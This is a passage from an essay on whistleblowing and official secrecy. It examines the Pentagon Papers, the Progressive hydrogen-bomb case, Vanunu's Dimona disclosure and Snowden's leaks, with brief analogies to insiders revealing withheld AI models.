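These attempts easily meet Delmas's requirement to try other routes before going public. They were not clearly lawful, since Ellsberg doubted that the law treated giving classified papers to a senator differently from giving them to a newspaper. But they left the decision to elected politicians, unlike Theodore Hall's approach to Soviet intelligence. Senator Mike Gravel eventually agreed to help, and put the papers Ellsberg gave him into the congressional record in June 1971, after the newspapers had started to publish.

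In March 1971, Ellsberg let Neil Sheehan, a *New York Times* reporter he had known in Vietnam, read the study and take notes but not copy it. Before allowing copies, he wanted some assurance that the newspaper would publish the documents and give them many pages. He also feared that the FBI would seize his own copies before anything appeared. Sheehan waited until Ellsberg was out of town, then he and his wife took the papers to a copy shop. According to The Intercept (2023), Sheehan lied to his source. In *Daniel Ellsberg’s Relations with Neil Sheehan*, Ellsberg writes that when he agreed to hand over copies in April, he did not know that a team at the newspaper had been working from its own set for more than a month.

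Ellsberg chose his recipient carefully, as Walzer demands, but even that gave him little protection. He went to one of the most respected newspapers in the world and lost control of the papers almost as soon as he showed them to a reporter. He also left some material out, which was a more reliable precaution.

Ellsberg kept four volumes from the newspapers and gave them only to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. They covered thirteen attempts at peace talks under Johnson, including one sponsored by Poland and a secret contact in Paris in 1965. The University of Texas Press, which later published the volumes, writes that Ellsberg conceded they were especially sensitive. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he held them back to avoid interfering with continuing diplomacy. American and North Vietnamese negotiators were still meeting in Paris, and a government that had carried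 messages in confidence might not do so again if *The New York Times* revealed its role.

Nobody could have built a weapon from the negotiating volumes or the rest of the study, so Ellsberg was choosing which conduct to disclose according to the harm each disclosure might do. Withholding the volumes had a drawback, because voters had good reason to ask whether their government had missed a chance to end the war. He seems to have meant to withhold them only temporarily. He wrote in Common Dreams (2011) that the Senate should have released them by the end of the war in 1975 at the latest.

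### New York Times v. United States

*The New York Times* began its series on the Pentagon Papers on 13 June 1971. Attorney General John Mitchell asked it to stop, and when it refused, the government went to court. Judges temporarily stopped publication, first by the *Times* and then by *The Washington Post*, which had also obtained some of the papers. The Supreme Court heard both cases on 26 June and ruled six to three for the newspapers on 30 June.

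In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority held in a very short joint opinion that any prior restraint carries a heavy presumption against it, that the government must justify the restraint, and that the government had not done so. The justices agreed on little else, and all nine wrote separately.

Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the Constitution left judges virtually no power to stop the press. Black praised the newspapers for revealing how the government had led the country into war. Douglas read the items the government considered most dangerous and observed that they were "all history, not future events", none more recent than 1968. William Brennan would have allowed even a temporary order only on proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a ship already at sea. He said judges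 might also be able to suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, but the government had not claimed the study could do this.

Potter Stewart and Byron White were much less comfortable. Stewart believed that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, and he warned that the newspapers might still face prosecution. Both noted that Congress had passed no law authorising such an injunction. Thurgood Marshall relied mainly on this point, noting that Congress had rejected proposals in 1917 and 1957 that would have made the newspapers' conduct a crime. In a footnote, he listed laws that Congress had passed to protect particular secrets, including the one on atomic energy.

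If Stewart and White had voted the other way, the government would have won five to four. Both justices expected publication to do harm, so the ruling was not a finding that the leak was harmless or that Ellsberg had been right. To block publication, the government needed to show a much more certain and immediate danger or have a suitable statute.

The three dissenters, Chief Justice Warren Burger, John Harlan and Harry Blackmun, objected to the haste. Burger noted that the *Times* had studied the papers for three or four months and then insisted that the public's right to know could not wait another week. He thought the newspaper should have let officials review the material before publication. Harlan would have let judges check only that the subject concerned foreign relations and that the head of the responsible department had personally decided that disclosure would do irreparable harm.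 Under his rule, a government that had deceived the public about a war could have kept the evidence secret on its own word. Ellsberg had already answered this kind of argument in a television interview with Walter Cronkite on 23 June. According to the transcript on Famous Trials, he said officials should not decide what the public needs to know about how well they do their jobs.

Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case, gave the justices a sealed list of the most dangerous items, which included the negotiating volumes. The newspapers did not have those volumes because Ellsberg had withheld them, and with them some of the material on which the government's case was strongest. In 1989 Griswold wrote in *The Washington Post* that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. His admission supports Benkler's complaint that officials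 exaggerate the harm from leaks, but it applies only to the published material, not to what Ellsberg withheld.

The age of the Pentagon Papers helped the newspapers in court but made the documents less useful to Ellsberg. Fulbright had asked him whether they weren't only history, and Mathias had turned them down for the same reason. Ellsberg came to regret not releasing documents from his Pentagon safe in August 1964, when Congress was about to authorise military action after a supposed attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. Senator Wayne Morse later told him that the resolution would never have left committee if senators had seen those documents. Nobody can check Morse's guess, but an editor would certainly have found current war plans harder to defend than a history. Waiting is one of Benkler's precautions, but it had also let the decisions Ellsberg wanted to influence go ahead.

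The ruling protected the newspapers but not their source. Ellsberg gave himself up on 28 June and admitted what he had done. This met Walzer's demand that a whistleblower act openly, though somewhat late. WFDD, a public radio station, reports that prosecutors charged him with espionage, theft and conspiracy, and that he faced up to 115 years in prison. They also charged Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague who had helped copy the study. In May 1973 Judge Matthew Byrne dismissed all the charges because of government misconduct. Agents working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and the government had failed to produce records of its wiretaps. The jury never reached a verdict, so the case did not settle whether a good motive, or the public value of a disclosure, could excuse an insider who leaks classified papers.

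### The nuclear papers that Ellsberg meant to release

Besides the Vietnam study, Ellsberg copied many thousands of pages on nuclear matters and kept quiet about them for decades, as Rice (2017) reports in *403 Minutes With... Daniel Ellsberg*. In his book *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg explains that he had worked on nuclear war planning before Vietnam. He intended to release the nuclear papers after his trial, and put Vietnam first because bombs were falling there. He gave the papers to his brother, who buried them in a hillside by a rubbish dump in New York State. A storm in 1971 washed the hillside away, and the brothers never found the papers.

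The book describes what Ellsberg wanted the public to know. In 1961 he drafted a question for the White House to send to the military chiefs, asking how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the United States carried out its plan for general war. They answered 275 million at first and 325 million within six months. Adding deaths in Eastern Europe, allied countries and neutral ones, Ellsberg put the total at about 600 million. He had also learned that President Eisenhower had secretly allowed some commanders to launch nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington, although the public believed that only the president could give the order.

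These are very serious disclosures of conduct. A citizen could use them to ask why the war plan would have killed hundreds of millions of people in China even if China had not joined the war, or who had agreed that an officer in the Pacific could start a war. Neither question requires knowing how a warhead works. Some of the material would have interested Soviet planners, who might have looked for weak points in the system of command, so Ellsberg would again have had to choose what to release. But his plan to disclose it shows that an insider can expose the gravest decisions in a nuclear programme without revealing a weapon design.

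### Howard Morland and Restricted Data

The hydrogen bomb case of 1979 concerned an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons. He had no security clearance and had never promised to keep the government's secrets. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, commissioned the article, and he worked out the bomb's basic principles from published material, visits to weapons plants and conversations with people who knew the subject. The court therefore had to consider the article's content without the complication of a broken promise.

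The article was titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The magazine reasoned that if a freelance writer could discover the country's most closely guarded secret, so could any government that wanted a hydrogen bomb. If so, secrecy did little to stop foreign states but discouraged Americans from asking about weapons their government built in their name. The magazine meant the article as criticism of an institution and included the technical content as proof.

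On 27 February the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the text to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Burger had wanted the *Times* to give the government a similar chance to review its material in 1971. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

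Most government secrets begin when an official decides that a document is sensitive and classifies it. *Restricted Data* works differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies the term to all data on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

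Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is secret until the government declassifies it, even if no official has ever marked it as classified. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On the government's reading, a private citizen who works out a fact about bomb design at home may not publish it. The Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation, and it allows the government to ask for an injunction. The government had no such statute to rely on in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971.

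The Atomic Energy Act does not exactly separate information about an institution's conduct from information that gives readers a technical capability. Congress defined Restricted Data by subject, regardless of what a reader might do with the information. The definition covers the use of atomic weapons as well as their design, so it could have applied to some of Ellsberg's nuclear papers. It also covers production, so a critic of a weapons factory may need facts that count as Restricted Data.

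### Judge Warren's reasons

The case went to Robert Warren, a federal district judge. He set out his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

Warren first considered what the article would add to public knowledge. The magazine maintained that everything in the article was already public. Hans Bethe, the physicist who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, swore that its design ideas did not appear in the open literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew them. Warren accepted Bethe's statement, along with the government's argument that scattered public facts can become dangerous when someone selects and combines the right ones. He gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

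Taylor's feat supports Morland's case as much as the government's. It shows that an ordinary reader could not have done the same work, but the government was worried about foreign weapons laboratories, which employ people like Taylor.

Warren wrote that the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because a hydrogen bomb also requires a large industry and many skilled scientists. He feared that it might help a medium-sized country avoid unworkable approaches and finish sooner. Hall and Fuchs had done the same kind of harm by saving a rival time. Warren recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked one simple idea about chain reactions, and that for about a year no other nuclear physicist noticed the mistake. He also observed that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, which suggested that the secret was harder to find than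 the magazine claimed.

Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted an informed debate on nuclear weapons. Warren called this a "laudable crusade", but found "no plausible reason" why readers needed the technical details to take part. He expected publication to damage non-proliferation, a cause the magazine supported.

Warren gave three reasons for treating *The Progressive* differently from *The New York Times*. The Pentagon Papers were historical, covering events three to twenty years old. The government had given no convincing reason in 1971 to think that publishing them would do more than embarrass the country. The third difference, which he called the "most vital", was that the government now had a specific statute.

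Warren's account of 1971 is too simple. Stewart and White expected the Pentagon Papers to cause real harm, but they voted for the newspapers because that harm was not certain or immediate enough. The comparison of content is stronger. The Vietnam study showed how American officials had made and defended old decisions, while an enemy might have learned something about making a weapon from Morland's article. Warren relied on this difference when he concluded that an injunction would be justified even without the statute.

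Warren also compared the consequences of a mistake. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct him. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this the "disparity of risk". On its own, this argument can justify suppressing almost anything about nuclear weapons, however small the chance of harm. It would have justified suppressing Ellsberg's account of the war plans. The argument is more reasonable when combined with Warren's finding that readers could judge nuclear policy without the technical passages, because the public then loses little when a judge is too cautious.

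Warren had more trouble showing that the harm would be immediate. He found that the article would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage", nearly repeating Stewart's words. Yet he acknowledged that a country would still need factories, scientists and years of work to use what it had learned. Elsewhere he wrote that the article "could" help such a country, and Brennan had specifically rejected predictions of what publication "could" or "might" do. Warren replied that time can be decisive in developing weapons, citing Hitler's failure to get his V-1 and V-2 weapons ready soon enough to affect the war. But helping another country shorten its programme is still a much less immediate harm than telling an enemy where to find a troopship that night.

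Judge Warren hoped to avoid ruling. On the morning of 26 March he offered to appoint five mediators, who would try to settle the disputed passages within ten days. Two would be senior weapons scientists, two would come from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge would be chair. The magazine's lawyer, Earl Munson, answered that the editors would not compromise their right to publish, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Warren then granted the injunction. The encyclopedia article *U.S. v. The Progressive* describes it as the first of its kind in American history, although judges had briefly stopped the *Times* and the *Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971 while they considered those cases.

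### How the case collapsed

The government had trouble keeping the secret while it fought the case. By calling parts of the article Restricted Data, it confirmed to foreign intelligence services that Morland was at least partly correct. Other people began to look for the information themselves. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos, where officials had placed them by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused in June.

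Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected material on nuclear weapons, then wrote a long letter to Senator Charles Percy. He criticised the government's handling of secrets and explained how he thought the bomb worked. He sent copies to several newspapers. The government got a court order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, but on 16 September *The Madison Press Connection*, a small paper in Wisconsin, printed the letter. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* the next day.

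Appeals were already pending, but the judges no longer had anything to decide. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, dismisses the appeals without giving reasons. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides a precedent for later decisions on classified information. It can only be a persuasive precedent, because a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. Warren expected the case to reach the Supreme Court, which might have decided whether Congress can make a citizen's own deductions secret and how immediate the danger from technical information must be. Neither the Supreme Court nor any court of appeals has ruled on the distinction he drew.

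Publication did not lead to the rapid spread of hydrogen bombs that the government feared. Since 1979, India and North Korea have claimed to have tested one, though many experts doubt India's claim. No public evidence connects either programme to Morland's article. This is consistent with Warren's view that industry is the larger obstacle. It does not prove that the article helped nobody, because a government that saved some months of work would not announce it.

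### Technical content as criticism

Hansen's letter strengthened Morland's factual claim. A second outsider had worked out much the same design, and the secrecy system had failed to protect its most valuable information even on its own library shelves. Americans learned something true and important about an institution from the article and the dispute around it. Technical information can therefore expose wrongdoing, as documents about decisions can, and people who publish it don't necessarily want others to use it.

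Morland had two arguments, however, and they support different conclusions. He said that the information was already public, so printing it would do little harm and would show that the secrecy was pointless. He also said that if it wasn't public, it should be, so that ordinary citizens could have informed opinions about nuclear weapons. In that case he would have been publishing a real secret that might help a foreign weapons programme, and he needed a much better reason. Knoll relied on both arguments when he called the secrecy system "oppressive and ineffective".

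Scientists took both sides. Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, supported the magazine with an affidavit that used one of Bethe's own published articles as a source. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged the editors to consider the harm they might do to non-proliferation and press freedom. Its director, Jeremy Stone, did not defend secrecy for its own sake. In its brief, as Warren summarises it, the federation predicted that other technologies would raise the same problem. Research on recombinant DNA, for example, might one day reveal a means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising questions that the public urgently needed to discuss. The federation wanted the two sides to negotiate a way to separate the dangerous details from the public debate and avoid a court case that might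 set a bad precedent for the press.

That reply is persuasive because the magazine could have made most of its case without the design. It could have described how a writer with no clearance worked it out, and reported that government experts had recognised the result as substantially right. The lawsuit itself was official confirmation. Such an account would have shown readers that an outsider could discover the secret, without revealing it to them.

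Morland's defenders can object that readers would have had to trust the same officials whom the magazine accused of misusing secrecy. Those officials could have denied that he was right, or cut embarrassing passages and called the cuts technical. The objection has some force and explains why an editor would refuse to let the Department of Energy rewrite an article. It is weaker against the panel Warren proposed, which would have given the media as many seats as the weapons scientists. The editors rejected the panel too, because they thought no outsider should decide what they could print.

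Even at its best, Morland's argument applies only to secrets that people without access can discover. He proved that the information was discoverable by working it out himself. An insider who hands over a protected file doesn't show that an outsider could have discovered its contents. The weights of an AI model are an extreme case, because a journalist could not reconstruct them from published material.

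## Mordechai Vanunu and Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons

Unlike Howard Morland, who had no access to the weapons programme he wrote about, Mordechai Vanunu worked inside one for almost nine years, as a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear research centre in the Negev desert. In 1986 he told a British newspaper that Israel was making nuclear weapons there on a large scale. His disclosure is the closest historical parallel to an AI employee revealing a withheld model. Israel had a powerful capability that it would not admit to, and Vanunu was trying to let outsiders know that it existed and how large it was, not to help anyone copy it.

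### The secret at Dimona

Israel began its nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s and built the Dimona reactor with French help. Its governments have never confirmed or denied having the bomb, saying only that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. This policy of nuclear ambiguity gives hostile neighbours reason to fear an Israeli bomb while making them less likely to respond by openly building their own. It also avoids conflict with an American law against giving military aid to countries that acquire nuclear weapons illicitly.

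MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cites a poll from about 1976 in which 62% of Israelis were convinced that their country had the bomb and only 4% believed that it had none. But the public did not know how many weapons Israel had or of what kind. American inspectors visited Dimona in the 1960s but missed the plant that extracted plutonium for bombs, which Israel had hidden underground. In *Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner by Avner Cohen and Marvin Miller* (1994), Kintner, one of the inspectors, described their thorough search and was shocked to learn that the Israelis had fooled his team.

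Vanunu started at Dimona in November 1976 and worked in several parts of the site, including the hidden plant. In September 1985, shortly before he left, he smuggled in a camera and took about 60 colour photographs on two consecutive nights, including shots of a control room and mock-ups of bomb components. He left Israel in January 1986 and eventually reached Sydney.

In Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, Peter Hounam, the *Sunday Times* reporter who interviewed him, explains why Vanunu spoke out. Vanunu was alarmed by the number of weapons and by signs that Israel was developing hydrogen bombs. He also objected that neither the public nor the Knesset, Israel's parliament, knew what was going on. Hounam doubts Vanunu would have spoken out if Dimona had made only a handful of bombs as a last resort.

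Money makes it less clear that Vanunu was a principled insider. A freelance journalist had encouraged him to sell his story, and JTA's *Behind the Headlines*, a news agency report from November 1986, describes him as having "sold" plans of the facility. Vanunu wrote that he meant to share the money with his church. The British nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby, who questioned him for the newspaper, thought he was "acting ideologically", according to Scoop's *Israeli court says nuclear hero must remain*. Vanunu's later conduct supports Barnaby's view, because he lost a chance of parole by refusing to promise never to speak about Dimona.

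### The problem of proof

If Vanunu had said only that Israel had more than a hundred nuclear weapons, his claim would have been one more rumour. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, an analysis of the affair, notes that his revelations were not entirely new but, unlike earlier ones, came from an identifiable source. To persuade anyone, he needed details that only an insider would know, such as what the equipment did and how much material passed through it, and many of those details would also be useful to a foreign weapons programme.

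An employee of an AI company would face the same difficulty, which also affects the 2026 reports on withheld models. The company can deny an unsupported claim that it is holding back a model, but the most convincing evidence, such as internal code or training records, might help a rival build one.

*The Sunday Times* had reason to be cautious because it had recently published fake diaries of Adolf Hitler. Hounam questioned Vanunu for nearly two weeks in Sydney, then brought him to London for almost three more weeks of questioning. The newspaper asked Barnaby, who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, to look for scientific flaws in the story. He found the testimony "totally convincing". He told the newspaper, in *Revealed* (1986), that Vanunu knew the details of the techniques and that Vanunu's figures for the flow of material through the plant confirmed how much plutonium it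 was making.

This was a good test because a hoaxer can easily invent one figure, but needs real knowledge of such a plant to invent many that agree with one another. Theodore Taylor, an American bomb designer who later ran the Pentagon's nuclear tests, separately studied the photographs and a transcript. He concluded that Israel had been a nuclear weapons state for at least a decade. Other scientists in sensitive British jobs agreed, but asked the newspaper not to name them.

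Expert vetting of this kind can separate the evidence for a claim from technical details that others could use. The physicists needed the transcript and photographs to judge whether Vanunu was genuine. Newspaper readers needed to know only who the physicists were, what they had concluded and roughly why. Edward Snowden later relied on journalists to separate the two in a similar way. A reporter working with an AI company employee could do the same by showing test records to researchers and printing their verdict without the records. The researchers would have to be independent of both the company and its rivals.

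Some doubts remained after vetting. Peter Hounam Investigates' *Mirrorgate* recounts that the rival *Sunday Mirror* called Vanunu a probable conman. In *Mordechai Vanunu*, an article on his website, Hounam recalls that the *Sunday Times* columnist Peter Jenkins insisted the story was untrue, and that others at the paper wanted to delay it because Vanunu had by then disappeared. The editor, Andrew Neil, decided to publish, and the story appeared on 5 October 1986.

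### How the experts estimated the arsenal

The newspaper reported that Israel had assembled between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times the previous estimate. That would have made Israel the world's sixth nuclear power.

The estimate rested on Vanunu's production figures. He reported that the plant produced 1.17 kilograms of plutonium a week for 34 weeks a year, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Plutonium Production*, which comes to about 40 kilograms a year. At roughly 4 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for ten bombs a year, so 100 to 200 bombs would take ten to twenty years to produce. The newspaper said the factory had been making warheads for 20 years.

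Vanunu's figure for annual plutonium production was probably about double the true amount. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021) simulated the reactor in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* and compared the results with his testimony. They consider his account genuine, but some of his other figures imply only about 20 kilograms a year. Vanunu had counted the pieces of plutonium the plant produced each week, and he may not have known that some contained old plutonium that Israel was recycling into new weapons.

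Their estimates for each period add up to about 390 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1986. If Israel had used all of it, at 4 kilograms per bomb, it could have made just under 100 bombs. The bottom of the newspaper's range was therefore plausible, but the top was about double what the plutonium would allow. Some later estimates reached 400 warheads. The Irish Times' *Satellite sees little growth in Israel's nuclear facility* reports that photographs taken in 2000 cast doubt on those estimates, because the site had hardly expanded above ground in 30 years.

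Barnaby and Taylor were right about the witness, but the calculation based on his evidence was wrong. Researchers could easily make a similar mistake with a withheld AI model by correctly confirming that its test scores are authentic and then overestimating what it can do outside the tests.

### What the newspaper printed and what others could learn

*The Sunday Times* gave the story its front page and two inside pages. It printed the annual plutonium total, an estimate of the reactor's power and some of the photographs, with diagrams and a large three-dimensional drawing of the plant's six underground floors. It left out most of the photographs and many of Vanunu's notes on how the plant worked.

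The omitted material did not stay private. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin write that the complete set of photographs and more of the notes soon circulated among weapons experts and other interested people. American intelligence obtained many of the newspaper's interview notes. In 1989 Barnaby published *The Invisible Bomb*, which Vanunu later said contained all the secrets he had. Leaving technical details out of an article therefore keeps them secret only if the editor also controls the unpublished copies.

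Secrecy News' *Physicists Speak Up for Mordechai Vanunu* (2004) describes sworn statements that two physicists gave that year on how useful Vanunu's knowledge was. Barnaby said Vanunu had only an elementary grasp of nuclear physics and engineering, "precisely the sort of knowledge that you would expect a technician to have". He added that the information could no longer help anyone, since Israel would have changed its weapon designs considerably. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, thought hardly any physicist outside Israel still saw Vanunu as a significant threat.

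Barnaby and Rotblat were opposing restrictions on a man who had left Dimona almost 19 years earlier, so their statements do not establish what a foreign programme could have learned in 1986. The information was fresh then, and Barnaby had praised Vanunu's exact knowledge of the processes. But a technician can know a plant's operating figures without being able to design the plant, let alone a bomb. A government that read the article would still have needed a reactor, an extraction plant and a working weapon design. It might have learned which methods had worked for Israel, much as readers of the Smyth Report learned which had worked for the Americans. An enemy planning to bomb Dimona might have learned more from the drawing of the underground floors.

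Vanunu's disclosure was mixed, but its evidence of Israel's conduct greatly outweighed the technical help it gave. The newspaper could have reduced that help further by printing the size of the arsenal, the experts' verdicts and a few photographs, without the detailed drawing. Readers would still have had good grounds to believe the story.

The best argument for releasing the notes is that other researchers later used them to find the mistake in the production figure of 40 kilograms. If the newspaper had destroyed the notes, the mistake would have been much harder to correct. But researchers could have checked the calculation under supervision, without the notes becoming public.

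### Capture, trial and restrictions

Vanunu grew impatient in London while the newspaper looked for more confirmation. He began going out alone and met a woman who called herself Cindy and said she was an American tourist. She worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and persuaded him to fly to Rome with her on 30 September 1986. Israeli agents seized him in an apartment there, drugged him and took him to Israel by ship. He disappeared days before the story was due to be published. Neil told Sky News in 2004 that he still regretted not doing more to protect Vanunu, according to Press Gazette's *Relief for Neil as Vanunu is released*. The newspaper's careful vetting made the disclosure credible but also gave Mossad more time to capture Vanunu.

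Israel charged Vanunu with treason and aggravated espionage. A court tried him behind closed doors and in March 1988 sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of those years in solitary confinement. Hounam testified for the defence that Vanunu had neither spied for a foreign power nor sold secrets to one, and had made the facts available to everyone, including Israelis.

After Vanunu's release in April 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission. It told the High Court that he still had undisclosed secrets and wanted to reveal them. The court upheld the travel ban that July, according to Dawn's *Whistleblower Vanunu loses bid to leave Israel*, and later rulings also upheld it. In 2010 he served another three months for breaching the terms of his release, and he still could not leave Israel in 2026.

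Amnesty International UK's *Israeli Supreme Court's blocking Mordechai Vanunu's travel UK condemned* objects that what Vanunu knew in 1986 had since been public for almost 30 years. Charles Ferguson and Frank von Hippel argued more narrowly in a 2015 letter to the Israeli government, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Israel Should Allow Vanunu to Emigrate*. They accepted that he had broken the law, but thought it unjust to keep punishing him after he had served his full sentence.

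### Deterrence and the missing debate

Israel's case against Vanunu is that he betrayed secrets on which its survival might depend. Many of its neighbours had sworn to destroy it, and a bomb that nobody officially acknowledged could deter them without forcing them to respond. Shimon Peres, the prime minister who ordered Vanunu's capture, testified at the trial that the article had spurred hostile countries to try to "even the balance", according to J. Weekly. A rival government could decide to spend more on weapons because it had learned the size of Israel's arsenal, even if its scientists had learned nothing technical.

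Peres was not neutral in the case, and his claim is hard to test. Hostile governments already suspected that Israel had the bomb, so any later weapons programme might have had other causes. Hounam told the court that the disclosures had not weakened Israel militarily and had arguably strengthened it. That is plausible, because enemies who believe Israel's arsenal is larger have more reason to fear it. But if Hounam was right, Vanunu may have helped the deterrence policy he wanted Israelis to question.

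Vanunu's supporters argue that citizens had never been able to debate the programme. He said at his trial that he had wanted to force the government to bring it under closer scrutiny, as JTA reported when a newspaper published parts of the court record in 1999. Delmas objects that a person who leaks secrets in a democracy overrides a shared decision about who holds power. That objection is weaker if neither the public nor parliament knew enough to make the decision.

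Israel's defenders can point to the 1976 poll, in which 77% of Israelis surveyed thought their country should have the bomb if it didn't already. That support might count as consent to a small deterrent, but it is weaker evidence of consent to a hundred weapons or to hydrogen bombs, which the respondents did not know about.

*'No view on it'*, in the London Review of Books, states that during the 1973 war Prime Minister Golda Meir gave her defence minister permission to use nuclear weapons against Egyptian forces without consulting anyone else. *The Sunday Times* reported a more cautious version, in which she had nuclear devices moved to airbases. Even that version gives Israelis a strong reason to ask who could order a nuclear attack.

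The disclosure changed outsiders' beliefs more than Israel's conduct. Daniel Ellsberg, who later campaigned for Vanunu, said in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israel Trying to Gag Nuclear Whistleblower* that the rest of the world had recognised Israel's large arsenal since the disclosure. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having it. The United States continued its military aid, and in 2021 the Dimona reactor was still running without international inspection. Few Israelis joined the campaign to help Vanunu.

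## Snowden's surveillance files and the leaked hacking tools

Edward Snowden took far more material than Mordechai Vanunu, who left Dimona with about 60 photographs. Snowden, a computer specialist who worked for a contractor at the NSA's office in Hawaii, left in May 2013 with so many files that American officials can only estimate the number. He gave an archive of them to journalists, who used it to report how the agency collected telephone and internet records.

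Two later leaks included working software. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that most experts trace to the NSA. In 2017, WikiLeaks published documents, and then some source code, from the CIA's hacking unit. The Shadow Brokers gave anyone the means to do some of what journalists working with Snowden had reported the NSA doing.

### What the first stories showed

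On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published a secret court order to the telephone company Verizon. Every day for three months, Verizon had to give the NSA records of all calls within the United States and between the United States and other countries. The records showed both phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said, according to the report reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Guardian US*. The order also forbade Verizon to reveal that it existed.

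Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, had warned for about two years that Americans would be "stunned" by the government's secret interpretation of the law, but they could not explain why because the details were classified. The leaked order showed what they meant. It gave a hostile reader almost no new power, since nobody can collect a country's call records without the telephone companies, though a terrorist might have become more careful about using a telephone.

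A day later the newspaper reported on PRISM, a programme for collecting emails, chats and files from internet companies. The report relied on a 41-slide training presentation that described collection "directly from the servers" of Google, Facebook, Apple and others. All the companies that responded denied knowing of any such programme. Officials later described a narrower system, in which the government sent a company particular email addresses or other identifiers and the company had to hand over the matching communications. The reporters had probably read too much into a phrase on a slide. But companies and officials could respond publicly, and readers came to understand PRISM better.

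### The journalists and the "blueprints"

Snowden revealed his identity four days after the first story. In *Edward Snowden* (Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras, 2013), he said he had "carefully evaluated every single document" he disclosed and had held back others that would have made a big impact but might have hurt people. He had thought about leaking several years earlier, when he worked for the CIA in Geneva, but decided against it partly because most of the CIA's secrets were about people and he did not want to endanger anyone.

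Snowden gave the files to journalists whose judgement he trusted and left them to decide what the public should see. This largely satisfies Walzer's demand that a leaker choose recipients whose behaviour she can predict. It also added a second check before publication. For example, before publishing the Verizon order, *The Guardian* asked the White House, the Justice Department and the NSA whether they had specific security concerns.

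Some of the files were much more dangerous than the Verizon order. In a July 2013 interview reported in Associated Press' *Greenwald*, Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists, said that Snowden had thousands of documents that amounted to "the instruction manual for how the NSA is built". He said that someone who read them could evade the agency's surveillance or copy it. Snowden insisted that nobody publish these details. Greenwald explained that Snowden had needed to take sensitive "blueprints" to prove that his claims were true. Vanunu had also needed to take sensitive material to prove his claims.

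Greenwald added that publishing the blueprints would harm the government's interests as the government saw them, but not Americans or their security. That is hard to believe if the files would let a reader replicate the NSA's surveillance. Snowden's caution was better founded, because a repressive government could have used the files against its own citizens, who had no part in the dispute.

In the same interview, Greenwald confirmed that other people could gain access to the archive if the United States acted violently against Snowden, though he said it was "more nuanced" than an automatic release on Snowden's death. The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden revelations* reports that Greenwald also called full publication the American government's "worst nightmare". If Snowden withheld the blueprints to protect the public, he had no good reason to let their secrecy depend on his own safety,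 since a release would have harmed many people over something the American government had done to him.

### What the courts and Congress did

Before the leak, Americans had found it almost impossible to challenge secret surveillance in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a case brought by Amnesty International and others because they could not prove that the government was monitoring them. The Verizon order gave the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, that proof. It sued on 11 June, six days after the story appeared.

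The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand records "relevant to an authorized investigation". It argued that every American's call records were relevant because investigators might later need to search them for links to terrorists. In *ACLU et al v Clapper* (2015), three Second Circuit appeal judges rejected this reading and held that Congress had never authorised the programme. They did not decide whether it was also unconstitutional, and they left the lower court to decide whether to ban it immediately.

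The judges noted that the government's secret surveillance court had renewed the programme 41 times since May 2006. That court usually hears only from the government. Besides informing newspaper readers, the leak therefore let judges hear the opposing argument for the first time in a case that could stop the programme.

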